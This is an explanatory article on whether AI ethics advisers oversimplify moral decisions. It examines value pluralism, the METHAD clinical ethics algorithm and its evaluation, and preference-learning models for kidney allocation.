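# Can AI Ethics Advisers Avoid Oversimplifying Moral Decisions?

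## What does it mean to flatten a moral decision?

An AI ethics adviser is software that people consult about a decision in which moral values conflict. A hospital team might ask one whether to continue a treatment, a public agency might use one to rank applicants for scarce housing, and a private user might ask a chatbot about a family quarrel. The adviser often answers with a score, a yes or a no. Critics object that such answers lose things that matter morally. Here, flattening a moral decision means reducing its many morally relevant parts to a simple output that leaves some of them out.

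### A patient with dementia and cancer

*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a fairly common kind of case. An elderly woman with advanced dementia is found to have cancer. Chemotherapy may well slow the tumour's growth or even shrink it, but the benefit to her would probably be marginal to moderate, and the treatment would greatly reduce her quality of life. Patients normally make such decisions themselves, but she no longer can, so other people have to decide for her.

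A careful person would start with what she said about illness and dying while she could still judge, and whether she put any of it in writing. They would then ask what she seems to want now, and whether she would tolerate infusions and hospital visits whose purpose she can't follow. They would also need the medical facts: how much time the drugs would add, what those months would be like, and whether a milder regimen would be enough. They would consider the family too. *The Impact of Dementia on Cancer Treatment Decision-Making, Cancer Treatment, and Mortality*, a review of 55 studies, includes evidence that a patient's wishes do not always match those of relatives or doctors, and that quality of life is subjective and hard to assess. In *Cancer treatment decisions for people living with dementia*, Hynes, Hodges and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 family carers and found people under extreme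 strain even before the cancer diagnosis. A carer's exhaustion is awkward to weigh because it affects the care the patient will actually get at home, but also gives the carer a personal stake in the outcome.

Now suppose the team enters the case into a program that rates a proposed treatment from zero (against) to one (in favour), and the result is "treat: 0.5". METHAD, a prototype medical ethics algorithm, has this output format, according to Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*

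A score of 0.5 fits at least four situations. There may be strong reasons on both sides. There may be only weak reasons on both sides, so the choice matters little. The program may lack a fact that would settle the matter, such as an old letter in which the patient refused chemotherapy. Or the experts whose judgements shaped the program may have been evenly divided. A long talk with the family would suit one of these situations and a search of the records another, but the team can't tell from the score which one it is in. The team also can't learn anything from the score about the milder regimen that nobody entered. A score of 0.8 would be easier to act on, but it would leave out the same information.

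### Several duties and no common scale

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to another. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave a classic version of it in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but did not claim that the list was complete. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each would determine what a person ought to do if no other moral consideration counted against it. When they conflict, a person has to study the situation and judge which is more pressing, and Ross held that this judgment is never more than an opinion. In the cancer case, beneficence favours the extra months. The duty not to injure, which Ross thought more stringent, counts against chemotherapy because of the sickness it would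 cause. If a daughter promised her mother no more hospitals, that promise matters too, whatever the treatment might achieve.

Ross argued against the theory that our only duty is to produce the most good. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross doubted that anyone would think the extra unit justifies breaking the promise. A programmer can handle this example by giving promises their own weight, but that doesn't address Ross's further claim that the force of each duty varies with the circumstances and no general principle determines what to do overall.

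Weighting values also assumes that they share a scale. Two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both, but Ruth Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that they can still be comparable. A lifetime's achievement contributes more to a life than a slice of apple pie does, though no unit measures both. On Chang's account, some choices are hard because the options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and neither is better, yet they are not equal. Suppose that after much discussion neither chemotherapy nor comfort care looks better for a patient. Adding a drug that reduces nausea would improve the chemotherapy, so if the original options were equal, chemotherapy with the drug would be better than comfort care. A thoughtful doctor may still judge that it isn't, which would mean that the original options were not equal.

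Whether two options are equal or on a par affects what the team should do. Chang accepts that tossing a coin between equal options is rational. For options on a par, an ethics centre at the University of Oxford concludes that it still makes sense to deliberate hard and commit to caring about some of the values more than others. A score of 0.5 could stand for either situation. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that intervals cannot represent parity. If the proof is right, replacing the score with a range, say 0.4 to 0.6, wouldn't help.

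Philosophers dispute parity. Some think it is indeterminate which option is better, and others think we don't know which is. Chang's reply to the second group relies on choices where the chooser's own judgment settles the question, such as whether a week of severe pain hurts more than a year of moderate headaches. The woman with dementia can't report such a judgment, so ignorance surely plays some part in her case. It isn't the cleanest example of parity, and a doctor would be unwise to declare the options on a par before learning what can be known.

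### What remains after the choice

Suppose the team chooses comfort care and that choice is right. The obligation it overrides doesn't disappear. Moral remainder is what people still owe or regret after a justified choice between conflicting duties. Ross noticed that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress feels compunction, and ought to make it up to the promisee somehow. In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such conflicts and complained that moral philosophers had neglected the emotions involved. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) describes them as cases in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Williams's example was Agamemnon, who as commander ought to further the expedition against Troy and as a father ought not to kill his daughter.

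Some philosophers infer from the bad feeling people have in such a position that they do wrong whatever they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the counterexample of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. The medic will intensely regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, raises a different objection to Williams, asking why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Hospital advice needs only the weaker claim that either choice leaves the team with obligations, which a score for the treatment doesn't capture. The team owes the son an explanation if it withholds the chemotherapy he wanted, and owes the patient close attention to how she bears the treatment if it goes ahead.

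### Simplification and flattening

Advice can't include everything. The team either starts chemotherapy or doesn't, and a yes-or-no choice isn't flattening in itself. Ross concedes in a footnote that many features of an act make no difference to whether it is right, and adds that nobody may dismiss one as indifferent without considering it first. This suggests that simplifying means leaving out details, such as the patient's room number, that on consideration make no difference to the decision or to what people owe afterwards, while flattening means leaving out something that does make a difference.

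The line between simplifying a decision and flattening it depends on the case. Whether a patient will cooperate may hardly matter for a single injection, but it may be the deciding factor for months of infusions. The same input form can therefore simplify one patient's case and flatten another's.

The following division of flattening into four kinds of loss is this reference's own, and the kinds overlap.

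A tool can leave considerations out. For example, a program would probably take a patient's quality of life from a questionnaire. *Bereaved relatives' experiences during the incurable phase of cancer*, an interview study, points out that such questionnaires mainly cover physical symptoms, while psychological and spiritual matters become far more important once a disease is incurable. The program might therefore have no record of the patient's terror of the ward.

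A tool can fix trade-offs in advance. Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying years of life by a rating of their quality, which sets an exchange rate between time and comfort. With standard ratings, two women with the same prognosis get the same answer, even if one has always wanted to live as long as possible and the other dreads hospitals. Chang thinks such models are inaccurate at best if incommensurability is widespread.

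Flattening a moral decision can hide doubt and disagreement. In the systems that Byrnes and Robinson discuss, developers train a program on case descriptions in which each proposed treatment is labeled permissible or problematic, based on a consensus of clinical ethicists. If eleven ethicists split six to five over the chemotherapy and the developers recorded the majority view, the label would be the same as if the panel had been unanimous.

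The user may also skip the thinking. A doctor who sees "treat: 0.8" at the end of a long shift can act on it without phoning the daughter or asking what the patient used to be like. Even if the advice is correct, the doctor can't explain it to the family and has had no practice for the next case. A tired committee with ten cases on its agenda can do all four of these things without any software.

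### Kinds of tool and kinds of output

How much a tool flattens a moral decision depends partly on how the tool works. Principle-based algorithms calculate a recommendation from ratings of a case under a set of moral principles. One such algorithm, METHAD, draws on principlism, the approach to medical ethics built on beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy and justice. Models trained on people's choices infer what people value from their decisions in described cases, a method called preference elicitation, and apply the pattern to new cases. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, answer in ordinary language and can produce a verdict, arguments or questions.

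Any of these can serve as an advisory tool, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. In an automated decision, no person decides, as when a benefits system stops a payment by itself. In practice the difference can shrink. Byrnes and Robinson describe a dilemma. If staff are free to ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so consulting it is pointless. If they must obey it, nobody can stop its mistakes. The claim that consulting it is pointless seems hasty, since an unexpected score might make an undecided doctor reconsider. But Byrnes and Robinson have a good reply to the objection that human ethicists' advice is optional too. An ethicist gives reasons, which a doctor has to answer to reject the advice, whereas a bare score comes with no reasons to answer.

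That is the practical difference between a verdict, which tells people what to do or who is right, and an output that sets out reasons or questions. One of the two philosophers saw this difference as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth began refusing his antiretroviral drugs, and the nurses were torn between letting him stop and forcing him to take them. The ethicist explained how the case differed from others in which forced treatment is right, instead of giving a verdict such as "Respect the refusal." A single life-saving dose might justify force, but he would need these drugs twice a day, indefinitely, and their long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. The nurses could repeat that reasoning to the family and test it against new facts. For the woman with cancer, a tool might simply ask whether she ever talked about chemotherapy and how she reacts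 to needles. Some hospitals already do something similar through structured group deliberation.

### The arguments in the medical literature

Benzinger and colleagues searched four databases in September 2022 and collected the reasons that 44 publications gave for and against using AI in clinical ethical decisions. They sorted most of these reasons under the four principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Main reasons for | Main reasons against |
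|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Better predictions of what an incapacitated patient would want | Statistical correlations replace deliberation about the person; preferences are unstable |
| Beneficence | Reliable information, including in places without an ethics service | Errors in individual cases; poor grasp of context; no empathy |
| Non-maleficence | Less stress for relatives who have to decide | More stress when the program contradicts them; staff lose ethical skills |
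| Justice | Less bias in difficult assessments | Training data carry existing bias into the advice; institutions may tilt predictions to suit their budgets |

One paper raises the worry about flattening directly, arguing that ethical deliberation is "unlikely to be successfully reduced to a set of equations". There is also a serious argument for hoping that AI can help, because the human alternative is often poor. Several papers argue that relatives frequently choose treatments the patient would not have wanted, or have trouble telling their own preferences from the patient's. A daughter deciding about her mother's chemotherapy could make either mistake, and a decent prediction of her mother's preferences might help her catch it.

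The review lists arguments but can't show which are right. Twenty of the 44 publications were commentaries, and only one article drew on empirical research. The publications discussed five tools. Only one existed, and it was a proof of concept that its developers had tried only on hypothetical cases. Most of the arguments were about two of the tools, and none of the five was a language model. The publications also contained almost nothing about how people behave when using such tools, a standard topic in research on diagnostic software.

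## How does an ethics algorithm turn a patient's case into a recommendation?

METHAD is the only tool in the review by Benzinger and colleagues that had been built. A team of medical ethicists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich developed it. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes it in enough detail that a reader can follow a case from the input form to the final score and see where information is lost. METHAD only addresses whether doctors should give (or continue) a treatment, or withhold (or withdraw) it.

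### The choice of principlism

Philosophers have never agreed on whether consequences, norms or character ultimately make an act right, and hospital ethicists can't wait for them to agree before making a decision about a patient's ventilator. Meier and colleagues therefore built METHAD on principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress introduced in 1979 as a way to analyse medical cases without settling that dispute. The principles in principlism work like Ross's prima facie duties.

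Principlism was appealing partly because it supplies the same few factors for every type of case, and a programmer can turn those factors into numbers. Other approaches to medical ethics are harder to code, such as casuistry, which compares a new case with settled ones, and narrative ethics, which starts from the patient's own story. Meier and colleagues accept that these approaches suit some cases better, and they advise using METHAD only where people would also want guidance from principlism. A narrative ethicist would want to know why a patient dreads the hospital, but METHAD's users have nowhere to enter the answer.

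### Twenty questions about the patient

Staff describe the case by filling in twenty fields, alone or with the patient. Meier and colleagues based the fields on what clinical ethics committees usually discuss. They thought that many more fields would make the form a burden and that many fewer would lead to generic advice.

The opening questions establish how ill the patient is and what will probably happen without the treatment, since an extra month may matter much more to one patient than to another. For beneficence, users enter the expected gains in life expectancy and quality of life, and the likelihood of those gains. For non-maleficence, they enter the possible losses, their likelihood, and the patient's willingness to take the risk. Staff can take the quality-of-life figures from whichever questionnaire they think fits the illness. A slider records whether the patient would rather live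 longer or live better, which matters for treatments such as dialysis that prolong life but reduce its quality.

The questions about autonomy are the most complicated. Clinicians normally declare a patient either capable or incapable of deciding, but METHAD adds two grades in between, "marginally" and "moderately" capable. When a patient lacks full capacity, users rate how well any advance directive fits the present decision and how well a surrogate, usually the next of kin, knows the patient's wishes. A vague directive or a poorly informed surrogate should count for less. If nobody knows what the patient would want, the recommendation should depend on beneficence and non-maleficence alone.

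The form is fairly thoughtful, particularly its slider, which keeps the program from applying the same trade-off between length of life and comfort to every patient. For the woman with dementia and cancer, staff could enter an old letter refusing chemotherapy, but Meier and colleagues describe no field for a daughter's promise or her exhaustion. A missing field can do real damage. In their own example, a program trained on a form that leaves out losses in quality of life would learn to recommend any treatment with a large enough gain in life expectancy, even if the extra year meant excruciating pain.

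### From twenty answers to one number

The answers go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a graph whose nodes stand for things such as decisional capacity or beneficence and whose arrows stand for the influence of one node on another. Each arrow has a weight, which is positive if an increase in the first node raises the second and negative if it lowers it. For example, greater capacity raises autonomy, and an expected loss in quality of life lowers non-maleficence. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 arrows. The nodes include the three principles and the recommendation, which leaves at most 17 for the twenty inputs, so the software must merge or set aside some inputs before running the map.

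The map runs in rounds. *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a standard rule for updating such maps:

A_i(t+1) = f( A_i(t) + Σ_j w_ji · A_j(t) )

Here A_i(t) is the value of node i after round t, and w_ji is the weight, between −1 and 1, of the arrow from node j to node i. The sum runs over all the other nodes. The S-shaped function f converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. A common choice is f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a total of zero into 0.5, a large positive total into nearly 1 and a large negative total into nearly 0.

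Meier and colleagues describe METHAD's procedure similarly, although they don't mention a node's own previous value. Each node adds up the weighted values of the nodes that influence it, applies the S-shaped function and passes the result on. The program repeats this until the values settle, then reports the recommendation node's value as its score. In their tests, Meier and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or above as approval.

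The repetition can change the recommendation. In one example, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment with few risks. The score first rises sharply because the medical benefit is very large, then falls as the patient's full decision-making capacity begins to affect it. METHAD finally advises against treatment.

The team chose this kind of map as a compromise between explicit rules and deep neural networks. Rules such as "if the patient is an adult and fully capable, follow the patient's preference" are easy to read, but their conditions can only be true or false, and a realistic set would be long and convoluted. Deep neural networks can process vaguer information, but they need far more cases than anyone has collected, and their internal units have no obvious meaning. In METHAD every node has a name, so the ethicists on the team could say which nodes to connect, and anyone can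 check whether an arrow has the sign they would expect.

This partly answers Byrnes and Robinson's worry that ethics programs would be black boxes. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, calls the network highly interpretable but finds its concepts poorly defined. If METHAD indicates that autonomy drove a recommendation, a doctor still doesn't know what "autonomy" means in this patient's case, and people from different cultures may read the word differently. Meier and colleagues concede that the process will be more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists.

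### Two very different cases with the same score

The arithmetic is easier to see in an invented program with a single step. It is far simpler than METHAD, and its weights are made up. Users rate the benefit of a treatment, its harm, and how far the patient's wishes favour it (labelled "autonomy"), each from 0 to 1. The program then calculates:

x = 2 × benefit − 2 × harm + 2 × autonomy − 1

output = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

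An autonomy rating of 0.5 means that the patient's wishes point neither way, or that nobody knows them.

| Invented case | Benefit | Harm | Autonomy | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly helpful treatment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Clearly harmful treatment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| Grave conflict | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trivial conflict | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
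| Helpful treatment, patient refuses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The program does well on the two easy cases, but it gives both the grave conflict and the trivial one a score of exactly 0.5. The grave conflict might be an operation that would probably save someone's life and leave them in severe pain. The trivial one might be a cream that slightly relieves an itch and slightly dries the skin. Under METHAD's cut-off, both would count as approved. The program loses the size of the stakes when it subtracts harm from benefit. Printing the benefit and harm ratings next to the score would restore that information, which a more precise score could not do.

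Unlike the invented program, METHAD can also draw a diagram of how the principles weigh against each other in a given case. Someone who studied the diagram might well spot the difference between the cream and the operation. But Meier and colleagues also say that the score itself helps, since a middling value marks a borderline case that may need more scrutiny. In the invented program, that warning would appear for both the cream and the operation, though only the operation needs a committee's attention.

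Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that METHAD has no neutral midpoint and is therefore biased towards intervention, and Hildt calls the 0.5 threshold arbitrary. A neutral result at exactly 0.5 would change few recommendations, because a score with many decimal places will rarely land there. The bigger problem is that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite advice even though the program has barely distinguished the two cases. Labelling everything from 0.4 to 0.6 "undecided" would be an easy improvement, but it would still treat the operation and the cream alike.

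The last row of the table is the most alarming because the program approves treating a patient who has refused. Suppose the programmer responds by raising the autonomy weight from 2 to 3 and the constant from 1 to 3. The refusal now correctly scores 0.20. But for an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows, with a benefit of 0.8 and a harm of 0.1, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.48, and the program now advises against a treatment that would probably do a lot of good. Because the same few weights apply to everybody, a fix for one kind of patient can harm another. METHAD has more nodes and steps to help avoid this, but it still ran into trouble with the same kind of refusal.

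### Learning the weights from old cases

The Munich team used a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates evolution, to set the weights that determine how much autonomy counts against benefit, rather than choosing them itself. The algorithm starts with many random sets of weights, runs the training cases through each, and picks the sets whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers. It then combines these into a new generation, with occasional random changes. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives 100 random sets at the start and at most 100,000 generations as typical figures for an influential version of the method. METHAD's training stopped when performance reached a threshold or had not improved for a set number of generations. Because the algorithm selects weights only by how closely they reproduce the ethicists' answers, it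 may choose weights that an ethicist would not endorse as reasons.

The answers therefore matter a great deal. Meier and colleagues considered taking them from court rulings or public surveys, but law and ethics can differ, and a survey can't convey the detail of a clinical case. They settled on cases from clinical ethics committees, and used published collections so that the habits of their own hospital wouldn't dominate. Many of the collections suggested a solution. Where they didn't, the institute's ethicists supplied the decision they thought committees would most likely reach. To show the algorithm which factors mattered, the team also added copies of cases with a single value changed.

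During early testing, METHAD made errors when competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion. Most ethicists think doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die, but METHAD's scores for treating these patients anyway were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that patients usually want treatments with large benefits and small risks, so respecting autonomy and providing benefit favored the same decision in the vast majority of training cases. There were too few refusals for the algorithm to learn that autonomy can override everything else. The team reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor.

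The fix was sensible, but it relied on ethicists who already knew the right answer and noticed METHAD's mistake. They could do so because whether a competent adult may refuse treatment is among the most settled questions in medical ethics. Where ethicists are unsure, a similar gap in the training cases would be much harder to notice.

### How often METHAD agreed with the ethicists

Meier and colleagues divided the database's 69 cases in three different ways, each time training METHAD on two thirds of them and testing it on the rest. Genetic algorithms involve chance, so the team trained ten models for each division and averaged the results. METHAD favored the same decision as the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. On the scale from 0 to 1, its scores differed from the ethicists' answers by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

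| Type of case | Cases | Agreement on test cases | Average difference on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% | 0.17 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% | 0.25 |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% | 0.32 |
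| Mental health | 3 | 27% | 0.30 |

The drop from 92% to 75% is unsurprising because each round of training fitted 54 weights to roughly 46 cases, so many different sets of weights could have matched the training answers, some of them by accident. The result for mental health is worse than tossing a coin, but three cases are too few to draw much of a conclusion from. The result for futile treatment is more worrying, since hospitals might want help with disputes over whether to keep treating a dying patient.

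The percentages are also crude because they measure only whether METHAD and the ethicists fall on the same side of 0.5. A METHAD score of 0.45 counts as disagreeing with an ethicists' score of 0.6, while 0.55 counts as agreeing with 1.0, even though the ethicists were certain and METHAD's score was close to neutral. The 75% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often the ethicists favoured treatment. If they had favoured it in 60% of the cases, a program that always recommended treatment would have scored 60%.

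The result shows that twenty fields carry enough information to reproduce the usual verdict in most textbook cases, which is more than I would have guessed. It can't show that the verdicts are right, and Meier and colleagues say that committee decisions aren't morally objective. *An All-Too-Human Enterprise*, Tod Chambers's commentary on METHAD, raises a comparison with medical diagnosis, where some would say that only the correct answer matters, however one reaches it. But while a biopsy can later show which doctor was right about a tumour, no such test exists for the committee's verdict on chemotherapy, so matching the committee is the only available measure of success.

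Matching the ethicists' recommendations doesn't show that the program gave the right weight to the right things either, as the trouble with refusals illustrates. When benefit to the patient and the patient's wishes supported the same recommendation, a program that gave the wishes almost no weight would still have matched the ethicists.

Another reason to expect worse results on a ward is that the same team entered both the facts of each case and the answer. Someone who knows that a committee rejected a treatment may unintentionally rate its benefits a little lower. A doctor using METHAD for real would have to rate the benefits before anyone had made a decision. Coin and Dubljević point out that many of the inputs are subjective, so the result will vary with the person entering them. It would be useful to have twenty clinicians enter the same case separately and see how much the scores differ.

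### Why METHAD ignores justice

METHAD uses three of principlism's four principles. Meier and colleagues left out justice, which requires a fair distribution of healthcare resources, because people disagree about what is fair. Libertarians stress individual freedom, communitarians the welfare of the group, egalitarians equal access, and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. Policies also differ between countries. The British health service gives quality-adjusted life years a major role in allocating resources, the United States has traditionally expected citizens to look after their own coverage, and national guidelines on who should get an intensive-care bed during the COVID-19 pandemic differed widely. Any formula for justice would have built one of these views into the program. METHAD therefore assesses only what is good for the individual patient, and users have to settle questions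 such as cost themselves.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call this a missed opportunity and argue that an algorithm that omits justice is unethical. They argue that social and economic circumstances are closely connected to the other factors in an ethical decision, and that METHAD would operate in a healthcare system that is already unequal. They offer a better model, a system they helped develop that assists committees in deciding who may use genomic data. Its standard forms and machine-readable consent terms give every applicant an equivalent review, and rejected researchers can see why they were rejected and appeal.

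Meier and colleagues partly answered this in their original paper, saying that distributive justice matters little in most discussions of individual cases. They said fair procedure matters a great deal, so they wanted a program whose workings people could inspect and change. I think their decision is defensible for a pilot. Checking whether a proposed study fits a consent form is also a much narrower job than advising on a dying patient, so the genomic system doesn't prove that the harder task is possible. But Rahimzadeh and colleagues are right about the risk. A score of 0.8 for a patient who needs the last intensive-care bed looks like a complete answer, even though the program left out the other person waiting for the bed.

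### An earlier program and a rival model

The Munich team knew of only one previous attempt at an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006 in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. According to Meier and colleagues, it never got beyond an early prototype. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment and staff must either accept the decision or challenge it. A later version added a scenario about reminding patients to take their medication. The program used a form of logic programming that extracts rules, readable in plain language, from a small number of examples. The narrow scope made the task far more manageable, though METHAD later had difficulty with the same kind of treatment refusal. Such a program cannot advise on futile treatment or a disputed advance directive.

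Coin and Dubljević prefer to start from the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which holds that people judge a situation by combining quick evaluations of the person acting, the act, and its results. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, gives the example of an honourable person who keeps a promise and thereby bankrupts a company. The agent and the deed are good, but the consequence is bad. Coin and Dubljević grade each component from −2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. They argue that METHAD counts consequences twice, once as benefits and once as harms, and gives too little room to duty and character.

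Recording missing information is an advantage. But if a program simply added up the grades, they wouldn't solve the problem of the operation and the cream. A very good deed with very bad consequences (+2 and −2) and a mildly good deed with mildly bad consequences (+1 and −1) both add up to zero. Coin and Dubljević would avoid this at first by letting an AI decide only when all three components point the same way. That is a reasonable precaution for the rescue robot in their main example, which has to choose whom to pull from a collapsed building. It would be of little use to an ethics committee, because committees meet to discuss cases in which the components point different ways.

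The model also has some experimental support. Dubljević and colleagues asked people to judge short scenarios. The deed, such as lying or telling the truth, mattered most to the 525 participants who read low-stakes scenarios, while the consequences mattered most to the 786 who read scenarios that could end in death. *The push to create AI-friendly ethics codes is stripping all nuance*, a 2018 Quartz article, objects that these results only describe how people judge, that large numbers of people once judged slavery acceptable, and that the researchers tested only a handful of situations. People may approve of attacking someone to prevent several murders, but that doesn't settle whether it would be right to torture a child to save a city.

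Lozano agrees that the model is descriptive and doesn't address how people should reason. METHAD is largely descriptive too, since its training answers record what committees decided or probably would have decided, but ethicists who have discussed a case at length are a better source than survey participants who have read a few lines about it. If, as the experiments suggest, the deed matters most to people when little is at stake and consequences matter most when lives are, a program with one fixed weight for each will misrepresent people's judgements in either low-stakes or high-stakes cases.

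### Has any hospital used it?

METHAD attracted more than twenty commentaries, and its makers replied to some of them later in 2022. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, some criticisms concern how the team developed METHAD and others concern whether anyone should use such a system at all. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou made the second kind of criticism. They called METHAD a classic case of "technical sweetness", meaning roughly that the engineers had solved an attractive puzzle before asking who needed the solution. They also complained that the paper never explained why AI was the right way to help with ethical decisions.

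The team says it was testing whether such a program was possible. Meier said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* that they had not set out to develop a product for clinical use, and the article reports that they concluded machine intelligence wasn't yet sophisticated enough to pass judgement on real patients. In the original paper, the team suggests using METHAD to train students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee. Meier has since added a practical motive, which is that ethics committees take a lot of labour and can be slow to respond. That explains why a hospital might want help, but not why the help should take the form of a score.

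METHAD has not gone into clinical use, and there is no sign that any other purpose-built program of this type has. Meier wrote in 2026 that 75% agreement was good for a pilot but that real use would require much higher agreement. For now, Meier wrote, real ethical decisions are "best left to humans for the time being". Meier thinks the ideal tool would combine METHAD's definite numerical judgement with the verbal justification that a chatbot can give.

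Many clinicians already use AI tools for help with ethical decisions. The trade article *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* quotes the bioethicist Craig Klugman, who warns that clinicians could use such tools to bypass the hospital's ethicist. Healthcare professionals often dislike the ethicist's answer, and Klugman suspects that an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written a note in the patient's chart.

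## Can a model trained on people's choices capture how they judge?

METHAD's training answers came from ethics committees. Researchers who study kidney transplants instead ask people directly which of two patients they would choose, then fit a model to the answers. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) motivates this approach with a surgeon's account of a phone call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon, still groggy, had a few minutes to decide who would get the kidney and no time to look at the charts. A model of how this surgeon chooses when rested might help at such a moment.

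In one kind of preference elicitation survey, respondents read about two patients and choose who should get the only kidney. Each patient is described by a few attributes, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents and the number of drinks a day. After a few dozen pairs, a program estimates how much weight the respondent gives each attribute. Kidneys are a natural test case because about 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for one, although a national network sets the official allocation rules.

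### One weight for each attribute

The usual model gives each patient x a score:

u(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n

Here x_1 is the value of the first attribute, say 20 years of life gained, and w_1 is its weight. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the chance that the person picks A:

P(A over B) = e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Two patients with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 per year gained and 0.5 per dependent. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, for a score of 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependent, for a score of 1.5. The difference of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance of being chosen. In practice, the program starts with the person's actual choices and searches for the weights that make them most probable.

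The formula assumes that preferences are stable, so Monday's answers are evidence about Friday's. It also assumes that each weight is fixed, so a dependent counts the same whether the patient is 30 or 80. Finally, it assumes that trade-offs are additive, so extra years offset drinking at a constant rate, and enough of them can make up for any amount.

A hypothetical person doesn't mind a patient having up to two drinks a day but objects strongly to five. This person is indifferent between a patient who never drinks and one who has two drinks a day, but chooses a patient who has two over one who has five 95% of the time. A model that gives each daily drink a weight of w counts the first difference as 2w and the second as 3w.

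| Chance of choosing the lighter drinker | The person | Model, w = 0.4 | Model, w = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drinks against two | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| Two drinks against five | 95% | 77% | 95% |

The smaller weight gets both gaps wrong. The larger weight gets the gap right for the heavy drinker but penalizes the moderate drinker too much, and no single weight fits both rows.

A threshold fixes this. If the program counts only the drinks above two, the first gap becomes zero and the second becomes three drinks, and a weight of 0.98 then fits both. A decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, could do something similar. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in models that first process each attribute with a learned rule, then apply a fixed formula such as Bradley-Terry. On kidney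 choices, these models match or beat the accuracy of earlier ones and remain readable, but they still have only the choices to learn from.

### What twenty people said about their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked people to explain their choices as they made them. Between January and July 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the US public online. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation, said which patient attributes should count, then chose between patients in three pairs. The first pair used two attributes the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everybody and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers.

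Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them thought the suffering of one child who loses a parent was already enormous and didn't want to weigh it against the suffering of two. Others took waiting time seriously only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two said that child dependents matter only when the children or the patient is young, which breaks the assumption that each factor has a fixed weight.

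In the third pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 and had none. Twelve people chose A. One participant, who found the choice really difficult, fell back on years of life and chose B. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. A third chose A because ten years could be enough for a child to reach young adulthood, but said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would have recorded this participant's choice of A but not the moral remainder expressed in the comment.

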